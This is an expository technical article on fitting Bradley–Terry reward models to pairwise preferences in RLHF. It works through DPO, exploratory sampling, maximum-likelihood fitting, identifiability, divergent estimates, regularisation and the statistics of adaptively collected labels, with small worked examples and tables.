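# Fitting reward models to pairwise preferences gathered by exploratory sampling

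## Preference labels, reward models and the sampling loop

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. A reward model trained on those judgements takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, and further training then pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians. But each comparison still takes a person's time, so it matters which ones developers ask for.

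### One comparison

The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that its information may be out of date. The user prefers the second answer.

The question here is the prompt, x, and each answer is a response, y. The preference label records the user's choice; y_w is the response the user preferred and y_l is the other. A policy, π, assigns a probability, π(y|x), to each possible response to a prompt. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The reward model, r(x, y), should give the Ramaphosa answer the higher score. Engineers often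 build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with a small "head" that outputs a single number.

The user supplied a choice, though, and not a score. Most of the work on reward models connects the two with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a choice depends only on the reward gap, the difference between the two rewards:

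P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the model in 1952 with taste tests in mind. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess tournaments in 1929, as Bradley acknowledged in *Paired Comparisons* (1982).

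Only the gap between rewards enters the formula, so the labels cannot determine the rewards' absolute level, however many there are. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change any predicted choice. This causes trouble whenever a method uses the rewards for anything other than comparing two responses to the same prompt.

The model also assumes that everyone shares one reward function. In Bradley and Terry's own small example, two tasters compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. One taster chose the first diet's pork in one of its ten comparisons, and the other chose it in seven. Scores fitted to the pooled choices rank that pork last, which roughly matches the first taster's preferences but not the second's. A reward model fitted to labels from many people averages over their disagreements in the same way.

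To fit the rewards, one looks for the function that makes the observed labels most probable. That means minimising the preference loss, the negative log-likelihood of the labels:

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where the sum runs over all the labelled pairs. A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the preferred response is ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it is behind by 1. The minimiser is the maximum likelihood fit.

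### From rewards to a policy, and back

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy for the highest possible expected reward. That tends to go badly. The reward model is accurate only for responses somewhat like those that people labelled, and a policy that drifts far from them can end up exploiting its errors. The usual remedy is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this stage of training. The result is the KL-regularised objective:

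J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

The first expectation is over prompts and responses drawn from π, and the second is over prompts only. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in full, and it is short. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

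Σ_y π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Now define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and rescaling:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The factor Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Put this in place of r in the quantity to maximise, and the terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

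β log Z(x) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_r(·|x)).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_r. So π_r is the optimal policy, and the maximum value for that prompt is β log Z(x).

Suppose the two answers about South Africa are the only possible ones, π_ref gives the Zuma answer a probability of 0.8 and the Ramaphosa answer 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. The optimal policy then gives the Ramaphosa answer a probability of 0.40 with β = 1, 0.65 with β = 0.5, and more than 0.999 with β = 0.1. A small β lets the rewards override the reference policy almost completely. But because the formula multiplies by the probability under π_ref, a response with zero probability under π_ref also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward.

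The rearranged equation can also be used to recover rewards from a policy. Any policy π is optimal for the rewards β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. This scaled log-ratio is the policy's implicit reward. In the example with β = 0.5, the implicit rewards of the two answers are −0.41 and 0.59. Neither equals the original reward, but they differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards do. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference, so the term β log Z(x), which involves a sum over every possible response, cancels.

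Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, puts the implicit reward into the preference loss:

L(π) = −Σ log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

Minimising this loss fits the policy to the labels directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In principle, this does not restrict which reward functions can be represented. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if π_ref gives every response some probability, every reward function is the implicit reward of exactly one policy, up to the arbitrary constant for each prompt.

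For the same reason, a change to the reward loss can usually be written as a change to a policy loss. The change might give some pairs more weight than others, or add a term that favours certain reward functions. Replacing every r in the altered loss with the implicit reward produces a loss in π, and a reward function minimises the altered reward loss exactly when its optimal policy minimises the policy loss. This holds only if the added term does not depend on the arbitrary constant, which does not affect the policy.

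*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) works through an example of this, value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO). Written in terms of the reward, VPO's extra term is the value that the best policy would attain under r, measured relative to a fixed comparison policy so that the constant cancels. This puts a maximisation over policies inside the fit, which looks computationally demanding, but the closed-form solution removes it. Written in terms of the policy, the term reduces to an average of log π(y|x) over responses drawn from the comparison policy. Much of the research on exploration consists of additions of this kind. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes its addition as a one-line change to DPO.

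The two routes are exactly equivalent in theory, where the policy can be any function and the optimiser always finds the minimum, but they can give different results with real networks. Liu and colleagues judge that a separate reward model can do better when labels are scarce or the assumed model of preferences is wrong, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy network is flexible enough to capture the preferences. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried updating a policy without a reward model as labels came in (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026). Their best result was somewhat better than training on data gathered in advance, but well short of their result with a reward model.

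### One turn of the loop

So far we have taken the labelled pairs as given. In practice someone has to generate them, and the policy being trained is the natural source, which makes the procedure a loop.

In the example with two answers, let β = 0.5 and let the policy start as π_ref. The policy draws two responses to the prompt. With probability 0.68 they are the same, and comparing them provides no information about preferences. Otherwise, a labeller sees both answers and chooses one. Suppose the labeller picks Ramaphosa, the pair is added to the dataset, and the reward model, refitted on all the data gathered so far, gives that answer a reward 1 higher than the other. Updating the policy then raises the probability of the Ramaphosa answer from 0.2 to 0.65. The next pair comes from this new policy, which draws the same response twice with probability 0.54. The labels therefore affect which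 comparisons people see next, because they change the rewards used to update the policy.

DPO merges the refit and the policy update into one step. Methods also differ in how many labels they collect between refits. In one version that Asghari and colleagues tested, the policy generates sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, and two of each sixteen, chosen at random, go to the labeller. The labeller in their experiments was a simulator built on a much larger model that had learned from human choices. The reward model takes a small step on those 64 choices, and then the policy takes a step. Because the reward model can also score responses that nobody has labelled, the policy update contrasts the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the sixteen as well as the labelled pair.

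### Where the pairs come from

The simplest arrangement is offline training, which has no sampling loop. Developers draw all the pairs from π_ref, have people label them, and fit once. Rafailov and colleagues present DPO this way. Xie and colleagues point out that offline training confines the policy to behaviour that the initial model and the labelled pairs already support well.

Passive sampling draws both responses from the current policy and relies on the policy's own randomness for variety. Developers can increase that randomness. Asghari and colleagues, for instance, sample each token from the five most likely when they collect labels, but always take the most likely one when they measure performance. Passive sampling has an advantage over offline data because the pairs improve as the policy does. However, it has no way to seek out responses that the policy rarely produces. An excellent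 answer with a probability of one in a thousand will appear in about one pair in every 500, and until it does, no label can raise its reward directly.

Exploratory sampling means choosing responses so that comparing them gives the reward model new information. Much of the literature calls this "active exploration", as opposed to "passive exploration"; *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) defines the active kind as "the tailoring of interactions to elicit useful feedback". Methods differ in where they do this in the loop. Some generate many candidates and send the labeller the pair about which the reward model is least certain. Others leave the sampling procedure unchanged and alter the training loss so that the policy learns to favour unfamiliar responses. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second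 approach and adds to the DPO objective a bonus that is larger for pairs that differ from those already compared.

When pairs are chosen in this way, it is no longer obvious that the fit stays valid. Chen and colleagues introduce maximum likelihood for a dataset of independent samples, but in a loop the samples are not independent, because each pair depends on earlier labels. Exploration adds to the difficulty by deliberately favouring untypical pairs. If the fit does suffer, the loss might need to change, perhaps with weights that correct for how the pairs were chosen. Even if it does not, an extra term in the loss might still be worth having to encourage exploration. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of the next pair as a problem of experimental design, in which each comparison should add as much information as possible about the reward. However, a fitted reward model does not by itself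 show where it is likely to be wrong, which leaves the question of how to use the fit to choose the next comparison.

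## Fitting rewards by maximum likelihood

Whether exploratory pairs harm the fit depends on how each label affects it. The gradient of the preference loss gives the direction in which a label moves the rewards, and the curvature of the loss determines how tightly the labels constrain them.

### The likelihood and its gradient

Let c be 1 if the labeller prefers the first response of a pair and 0 if the labeller prefers the second. Write Δ = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) for the reward gap and p = σ(Δ) for the predicted probability that c is 1. The probability of the label actually given is then p^c · (1 − p)^(1 − c), which is p when c is 1 and 1 − p when c is 0. If the labels for a fixed set of pairs are independent of one another, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking the negative logarithm gives a sum:

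L = −Σ [c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)].

Because 1 − σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ), each term equals −log σ(d), where d is the preferred response's reward minus the other's, so this is the preference loss. Statisticians use the same loss in logistic regression to predict yes-or-no outcomes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences.

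The likelihood treats each label as random, but it can hold even if every labeller is consistent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it from labellers who each have a personal bias for each response and always choose the response with the higher sum of true reward and bias. If the difference between a labeller's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of labellers who prefer the first response is exactly σ(Δ).

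To find the gradient, start with the derivative of the logistic function, σ′(Δ) = p(1 − p). The derivative of log p is therefore 1 − p, and that of log(1 − p) is −p. The expression in square brackets has the derivative c(1 − p) − (1 − c)p, which simplifies to c − p. For a reward function with parameters θ, the chain rule then gives

∇L = −Σ (c − p) · [∇r(x, y) − ∇r(x, y′)].

Gradient descent moves θ in the opposite direction, so each label contributes the difference between the two reward gradients, weighted by the observed label minus the predicted probability. Labels that the model already predicts with confidence therefore hardly change it. If the first response's reward is higher by 3, p is about 0.95. A label that agrees then has a weight of 0.05, and one that disagrees has a weight of −0.95, about twenty times as large in magnitude.

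The gradient is zero at a minimum, so when every response has its own freely adjustable reward, each response's number of wins equals the number expected under the fitted probabilities, as Butler and Whelan (2000) note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

With unlimited labels, the fit minimises the KL divergence between the labellers' true choice probabilities and the predicted ones, averaged over the pairs shown. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) proves that this recovers the true rewards up to a constant if the labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and every pair has some chance of appearing.

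### Curvature and convexity

Much of the theory assumes linear rewards, r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a fixed list of numbers, called features, that describes the prompt and response, and θ holds one weight for each feature. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, have in mind the output of a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. Write z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) for the difference in features. The gap is then θᵀz, the gradient is −Σ (c − p) z, and differentiating once more gives the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian:

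H = Σ p(1 − p) z zᵀ.

The curvature in any direction v is vᵀHv = Σ p(1 − p)(vᵀz)². This is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it cannot be negative, and the loss is convex. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum, and standard methods can find one if it exists.

The label c does not appear in H, so given an estimate of θ, one can calculate how much curvature a comparison would add before anyone labels it. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) base their rule for choosing pairs on H in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for evenly matched responses, 0.20 for a reward gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 3, so the choice of pairs affects precision.

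In a neural reward model the features are trainable too, and the Hessian gains a second term:

H = Σ p(1 − p) ∇Δ ∇Δᵀ − Σ (c − p) ∇²Δ.

∇²Δ is zero for linear rewards but generally not for a network. Since c − p can have either sign, the curvature can then be negative. This happens in a network with only two weights, a and b, whose gap is their product, ab. If a single label favours the first response, the loss is 0.31 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but 0.69 halfway between them, where both weights are zero. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not convex.

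Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training finds the global minimum of a network's loss. They prove that if the network takes fixed features as its input, its predicted probabilities still approach the true ones as the number of labels grows. The proof assumes that the true reward function is smooth enough and that training brings the loss close enough to its minimum.

### Three responses and twenty labels

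Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, each with its own reward. Labellers prefer A to B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B to C in 6 of 10, but they never compare A with C.

A meets only B, so matching its observed and expected wins requires 10σ(r_A − r_B) = 8, which gives a gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4. C also meets only B and wins 4 times, so the gap between B and C is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that gaps add up, so the gap between A and C is ln 6. The fit therefore predicts that A beats C with probability σ(ln 6) = 6/7, even though no labeller has compared them.

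| Comparison | Labels | Fitted gap | Standard error | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| B over C | 6 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| A over C | none | 1.79 | 1.02 | 0.86 |

With many labels, the variance of a maximum likelihood estimate is approximately the inverse of the curvature at the minimum. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) prove this for the present model in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*. The curvature for the gap between A and B is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6, so its standard error is 1/√1.6 = 0.79. For B and C the curvature is 2.4. The gap between A and C is the sum of two independent estimates, so their variances add, giving a standard error of √(1/1.6 + 1/2.4) = 1.02. An approximate 95% interval for this gap runs from −0.21 to 3.79, which corresponds to a probability of 45% to 98% that A is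 preferred to C, so twenty labels are not enough to tell whether A is better.

Gradient descent can reach these values by starting with all three rewards at zero and using a step size of 0.1. At the start, every predicted probability is one half, so A has three more wins than expected, B has two fewer and C has one fewer. The first step moves the rewards to 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. B is now below C, although labellers preferred B to C, because its many losses to A lowered its reward. B does not overtake C until the third step. A fit that stops too early can therefore get the order of two responses wrong even when the labels compare them directly.

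### Gaps that the labels leave undefined

Adding a constant to all three rewards changes no prediction, so the Hessian in this example has zero curvature in that direction. Statisticians usually remove the ambiguity by fixing one reward at zero or by making the rewards sum to zero. The choice does not affect the gaps between rewards or the standard errors of those gaps, but it does affect the standard errors of individual rewards. Here the variances of the three rewards add up to 0.69 under the sum-to-zero rule, 1.04 if B is fixed at zero and 1.67 if A is. Wu and colleagues prove that the sum-to-zero rule always gives the smallest total, and recommend it.

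The reward has a separate arbitrary constant for each prompt. In a linear reward, for example, a feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses, so it cancels out of z and the labels cannot determine its weight. A network assigns some reward level to each prompt, but the comparisons within that prompt provide no evidence for it. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 2, we cannot conclude from the scores that the first answer is better.

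Training methods can work around the unknown constant in each prompt's rewards. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, the policy update uses each response's reward minus the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Losses with an optimism term require a definite reward level, which is set by fixing the average reward of a calibration policy at zero. People could also compare responses to different prompts, which would determine the differences between the prompts' constants. Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in the usual practice of comparing only responses to the same prompt.

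The same problem can arise within a prompt. If labellers compare A only with B, and C only with D, then adding a constant to the rewards of C and D alone leaves the predictions for both pairs unchanged. No number of labels on these two pairs can determine the difference in reward between A and C.

Preference datasets for language models consist almost entirely of such isolated groups. Sun and colleagues point out that a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 labels. They contrast this with a public "arena" for ranking chatbots, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model can be fitted with far fewer only because it shares parameters across responses, so what it learns from one pair carries over to other responses with similar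 features.

### Infinite estimates and the comparison graph

Suppose that A wins all ten of its comparisons with B. The loss from those labels is 10 log(1 + e^(−Δ)), which is 1.27 at a gap of 2, 0.07 at a gap of 5 and 0.0005 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. This can happen even when the true gap is modest. If the true gap is 1.39, as in the fit above, A wins all ten about 11% of the time. The curvature of the loss approaches zero as the gap grows, so the standard error given by the formula grows without limit, from 3.9 at a gap of 5 to 47 at a gap of 10.

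A pair with a single label always has this problem unless other comparisons constrain it. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, which makes its fitted lead over the third infinite. If it loses, which has probability 0.27, the third option's fitted lead is infinite, and a policy that maximises the fitted reward chooses the third option even though its true reward is 0. Exploration creates a similar situation whenever it tries a new kind of response once.

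In 1957, Lester Ford showed that a finite estimate exists, and is unique up to an additive constant, if and only if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected. This graph has an arrow from each response to every response it has beaten at least once. It is strongly connected if one can follow the arrows from any response to any other.

*ChoiceRank* (2016), a paper on inferring preferences from traffic in networks, uses a version of the following argument. If the graph is not strongly connected, the responses can be split into two groups such that nothing in the second has ever beaten anything in the first. Raising every reward in the first group by the same amount leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and makes any label between the groups more probable, so the loss never rises and no single finite minimum exists. If the graph is strongly connected, letting any gap grow without bound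 eventually makes some observed label nearly impossible. This increases the loss, which keeps the minimum finite.

Butler and Whelan show how to classify each fitted probability by following the arrows. The probability is strictly between 0 and 1 if paths run both ways between the two responses, 1 if a path runs only from the first to the second, and arbitrary if there is no path. Small changes to the example produce all three cases.

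| Labels (ten for each pair compared) | Paths between A and C | Fitted probability that A beats C |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B 8 times, B beats C 6 times | Both ways | 6/7 |
| A beats B 10 times, B beats C 6 times | Only from A to C | 1 |
| A beats B 10 times, C beats B 10 times | None | Arbitrary |
| A beats B 8 times, nobody compares C | None | Arbitrary |

In the third case the comparisons link all three responses, but the labels give no basis for ranking A against C, so a connected set of comparisons is not enough. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that one can check Ford's condition only after the labels are in. The paper derives a condition on the true scores and the planned comparisons under which the labels will probably satisfy Ford's condition.

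Linear rewards have an equivalent failure, which statisticians call separation. If some θ gives the preferred response the higher reward in every labelled pair, then scaling θ up always lowers the loss, so no finite θ minimizes it. A large network trained on pairs with one label each can often fit every label this way, and the preference loss then places no limit on how far apart the rewards can grow.

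### Keeping the rewards finite

One remedy is to restrict the rewards to a bounded set. Das and colleagues, for example, cap the length of θ. A minimum then always exists, but for separable labels it lies on the boundary, so the cap determines the size of the reward gaps.

The other common remedy is to add a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the loss. This is equivalent to giving each weight a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, including the flat ones, so the minimum is finite and unique. If the penalty is Δ²/2 on a single gap, ten wins out of ten give a fitted gap of 1.63 and one win out of one gives 0.40. The penalty also biases the fit toward zero, so eight wins out of ten give 0.90 instead of 1.39.

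*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the penalty when ranking an AI agent's attempts at the same software task. The method fits Bradley–Terry scores to at most 20 comparisons among eight attempts, so one attempt could easily win all its comparisons. It adds a squared penalty and re-centres the scores after each iteration, since only their relative values matter later.

Zhu and colleagues propose changing the labels instead. After each pass through the data, their iterative data smoothing moves every label towards the model's current prediction. Pairs with many labels still converge to the right probabilities, while those with very few have little effect on the fit. This caution is sensible when the dataset is fixed, but it looks less suitable for exploratory sampling, where the pairs with few labels are often the ones someone deliberately sought.

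### Training a neural reward model

Engineers usually build the reward model from a language model already trained to follow instructions. A head computes the reward from the final hidden state, the network's internal summary of the prompt and response. The rest of the network is called the backbone. Asghari and colleagues give the head random initial weights. They found that a small multilayer head did no better than a linear one, but they use an ensemble of multilayer heads when they need a measure of uncertainty.

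*Nemotron-Cascade* gives a full recipe for a reward model with a linear head on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, trained on 82,000 preference pairs. About 46,000 came from two public datasets, after the developers removed pairs that annotators rated as similar. They generated further pairs by taking good responses from a weaker model and bad ones from a stronger model, slightly changing the stronger model's prompt to make it go wrong. They argue that without this step, the good and bad responses would be too easy to tell apart.

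Training processes the pairs in batches of 256. For each batch, the AdamW optimiser, a refined form of gradient descent, adjusts the parameters with a learning rate of 0.000002. Training runs for one epoch, or one pass through the data, which takes only about 320 updates.

Training only the head takes much less compute. *OR Else* (2026) does this with a frozen one-billion-parameter backbone and a head that has one hidden layer and about a million parameters. Training takes three passes through 8,000 pairs in batches of eight, or 3,000 updates, at a learning rate 100 times higher. Freezing the backbone fixes the features, as the linear theory assumes, but the problem is still non-convex because the head has a hidden layer. A linear head would make it convex.

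A reward model's accuracy depends on the size of its backbone. *Nemotron-Cascade* compares reward models built on four sizes of Qwen2.5, using RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher. The result rose from 92.0 with 7 billion parameters to 95.2 with 72 billion. The smaller models' scores also depended more on a response's style than on its overall quality.

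### How many passes

Reward models get few passes through the data because they overfit quickly. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, that the loss on held-out labels can rise after the first epoch. *RLBFF* (2025) limits its Bradley–Terry models to one epoch for this reason, and *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that one epoch gave better results than longer schedules.

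Stopping early works partly because it keeps the gaps finite. When A wins all ten comparisons, gradient descent on the gap with a step size of 0.1 gives a gap of 2.3 after ten steps and 6.9 after a thousand. The minimum is at infinity, but training approaches it so slowly that the stopping time effectively bounds the rewards. One can set aside some labelled pairs and stop when the loss on them no longer falls.

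The evidence for a single epoch is mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to the original benchmark, trained a range of Bradley–Terry reward models and found that eight of the best eighteen had gone through the data twice. The two findings may be compatible, because benchmark accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while the loss also depends on the size of the gap. If A truly beats B 80% of the time, tripling the correct gap of 1.39 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the expected loss per label from 0.50 to 0.85, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving both responses the same score. A second epoch could therefore improve the ranking while making the probabilities overconfident. That would be a bad trade for exploratory sampling if the fitted probabilities help decide which pair to label next.

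Benchmark scores also don't reliably predict how useful a reward model will be for training a policy. *RewardBench 2* used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy by reinforcement learning. Once a reward model was reasonably good, a higher score brought little further improvement. Some of the top-scoring models helped little when their backbone and the policy had started from differently trained versions of the same base model. Asghari and colleagues start the reward model and the policy from the same language model, which rules out that mismatch.

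## How the choice of compared responses affects the fit

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the preference loss needs no correction for exploratory sampling, although the choice of pairs strongly affects how precise the fitted rewards are. If the model is wrong, the choice of pairs also affects which rewards the fit converges to.

### Why adaptive choice drops out of the likelihood

Number the labelled pairs from 1 to n in the order in which people saw them, and let h_t be the history before pair t, meaning all earlier pairs and labels. The sampling procedure picks a prompt and two responses with some probability q_t(x_t, y_t, y′_t | h_t), and a labeller then gives the label c_t. By the chain rule of probability, the whole record has probability

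Π q_t(x_t, y_t, y′_t | h_t) · P_r(c_t | x_t, y_t, y′_t),

where P_r is the Bradley–Terry probability of the label. Taking the negative logarithm splits this into two sums:

−Σ log q_t(x_t, y_t, y′_t | h_t) − Σ log P_r(c_t | x_t, y_t, y′_t).

The second sum is the preference loss. The first does not contain r, so it does not affect which reward function minimises the total.

The likelihood is the same as if the comparisons had been planned in advance. This holds even though the sampling procedure often consults a reward model, because that model came from earlier labels and is therefore part of the history. Suppose a procedure compares A with B and then compares the winner with C. If A wins both times, the likelihood is σ(r_A − r_B) · σ(r_A − r_C). Once we know the first label, the second pair is certain whatever the true rewards are, so choosing that pair adds no further factor.

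The argument assumes that a labeller's answer depends only on the pair shown. It fails if labellers tire, or if a run of very good responses raises their standards.

The gradient also shows that no choice of pairs pushes the fit systematically in the wrong direction. Each label's contribution is proportional to c − p, which at the true rewards averages zero for any pair and any history. Leiner, Dunn and Ramdas (2025), in *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification*, make a more general point about data from adaptive experiments. If the model is correct, the average remains zero when each term is multiplied by a weight that depends on the history and the chosen action but not on the outcome, which here is the label.

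### Dropping pairs because of their labels

Discarding a pair gives it a weight of zero. Developers can therefore discard pairs whose responses are too long or too alike without biasing the fit, but discarding pairs based on the labeller's answers would bias it.

Suppose A truly beats B 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. The current reward model scores A higher, and a clean-up script deletes half of the labels that contradict it, on the assumption that they are probably mistakes. Of every 100 labels, 80 for A and 10 for B remain. The fitted probability rises to 0.89 and the fitted gap to 2.08, and collecting more labels does not correct the error. In general, if the script keeps labels for the first response with probability k₁ and labels for the second with probability k₀, the fitted gap is too large by ln(k₁/k₀). The next reward model therefore gives A a larger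 lead, partly because the current model already scored A higher.

Asking for a second label can distort the fit in the same way. If developers ask another labeller whenever the first one contradicts the model, and keep only the new answer, A wins 96% of the labels they keep. If they keep both answers, every 100 pairs produce on average 96 labels for A and 24 for B, so A still wins 80%. Asking again is an adaptive choice of the next pair, which doesn't invalidate the likelihood. The distortion comes from deleting the first answer, because that selects labels by their outcome.

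Nemotron-Cascade removes pairs that annotators rated as similar, which is a milder form of selecting data by the annotators' answers. This tends to exaggerate the fitted reward gaps in the remaining pairs, because annotators most often favour the worse response when the two are close in quality.

### Why ordinary confidence intervals can fail

Even when the loss is valid, choosing comparisons adaptively can bias an estimate in a finite sample. Suppose that A and B are equally good, so B's true win probability is 0.5. A procedure collects two labels on the pair, stops if B loses both, and otherwise collects two more. B loses both with probability 1/4, which leaves its recorded win rate at 0. If B wins one of the first two, its final win rate averages 0.5, and if it wins both, 0.75. The overall average is about 0.44. It is below 0.5 because further labels pull the win rate back toward 0.5 after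 two wins, but the procedure collects none after two losses.

Pooling the labels from many such responses removes the bias, because B wins an average of 1.75 labels out of an average of 3.5, which is one half. The average win rate is too low only when every response's win rate counts equally, regardless of how many labels the response received.

Statisticians have studied this mostly in bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and observes a noisy payoff. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) points out that the sampling decisions can bias an option's observed average payoff and distort the usual confidence intervals. It cites earlier work showing that the bias is downward.

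A further problem persists however long the algorithm runs. The usual confidence interval assumes that estimates follow a bell curve across repetitions of the experiment. For linear regression, Leiner and colleagues cite a condition published by Tze Leung Lai and Ching Zong Wei in 1982, which requires the total information gathered to approach an amount predictable in advance. Common bandit algorithms violate this condition when the best options are equally good, because the option they come to favour then depends on chance. If an option receives 90% of the data in half the runs and 10% in the other half, its standard error is three times as large in the runs where it receives 10%. Calculating a separate standard error for each run does not fully solve the problem, because the allocation depends on the same outcomes as the estimate. The problem could easily arise in preference sampling late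 in training, when a policy's good responses have almost equal rewards.

Logistic regression has the same weakness. Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2021), in *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data*, show that suitable adaptive weights make the confidence intervals valid for large samples. Leiner and colleagues describe another remedy, holding the sampling rule fixed within each large batch. According to the reinforcement learning monograph by Chen and colleagues, bandit algorithms that always pick the option with the highest plausible payoff can also support valid inference.

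The fitted rewards can still converge to the true ones. But when the pairs were chosen adaptively, textbook standard errors, including those in this section, are not exact guarantees.

### An error bound and its coverage term

A finite-sample bound gives a guarantee without assuming a bell curve. Zhu and colleagues prove one for linear rewards, treating the compared pairs as given. Let θ* be the true weights, θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate within a bounded set and d the number of features. Write Σ_D for the average of z zᵀ over the n labelled pairs, where z is again the difference in features. If Σ_D is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

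‖θ̂ − θ*‖_D ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

C is a constant, and γ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the permitted reward gaps. The left-hand side is the square root of (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ_D (θ̂ − θ*), which is the root-mean-square error in the fitted gaps of the labelled pairs. The bound therefore guarantees accuracy, on average, for the comparisons people made.

What matters later may be a different comparison, with feature difference v. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

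|error in the new gap| ≤ √(vᵀ Σ_D⁻¹ v) · ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_D.

The square root on the right is the coverage term. It is large if the labelled pairs rarely differed in the direction v. If they never did, Σ_D is not invertible and the labels alone provide no bound.

Take three responses with separate rewards, and divide 20 labels between the pairs A–B and B–C.

| Gap of interest | Coverage term, labels split 10 and 10 | Coverage term, labels split 18 and 2 |
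|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| B over C | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| A over C | 2.00 | 3.33 |

Concentrating labels on the pair A–B makes the estimate of that gap slightly more certain and the estimates of the other two much less certain. When responses share features, a pair nobody has compared is still well covered if its feature difference is a combination of differences that labellers have seen often.

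Das and colleagues prove a similar bound for adaptively chosen pairs. Their bound has an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, so adaptive choice weakens this kind of guarantee only slightly.

Poor coverage is especially harmful when a policy picks the response with the highest fitted reward. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which this policy's expected shortfall in reward is at least 0.1 for any number of labels n above one. On the same problem, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the policy instead ranks responses by a cautious lower estimate of reward. The sampling distribution in this example depends on n, so some response remains poorly covered however large the dataset is.

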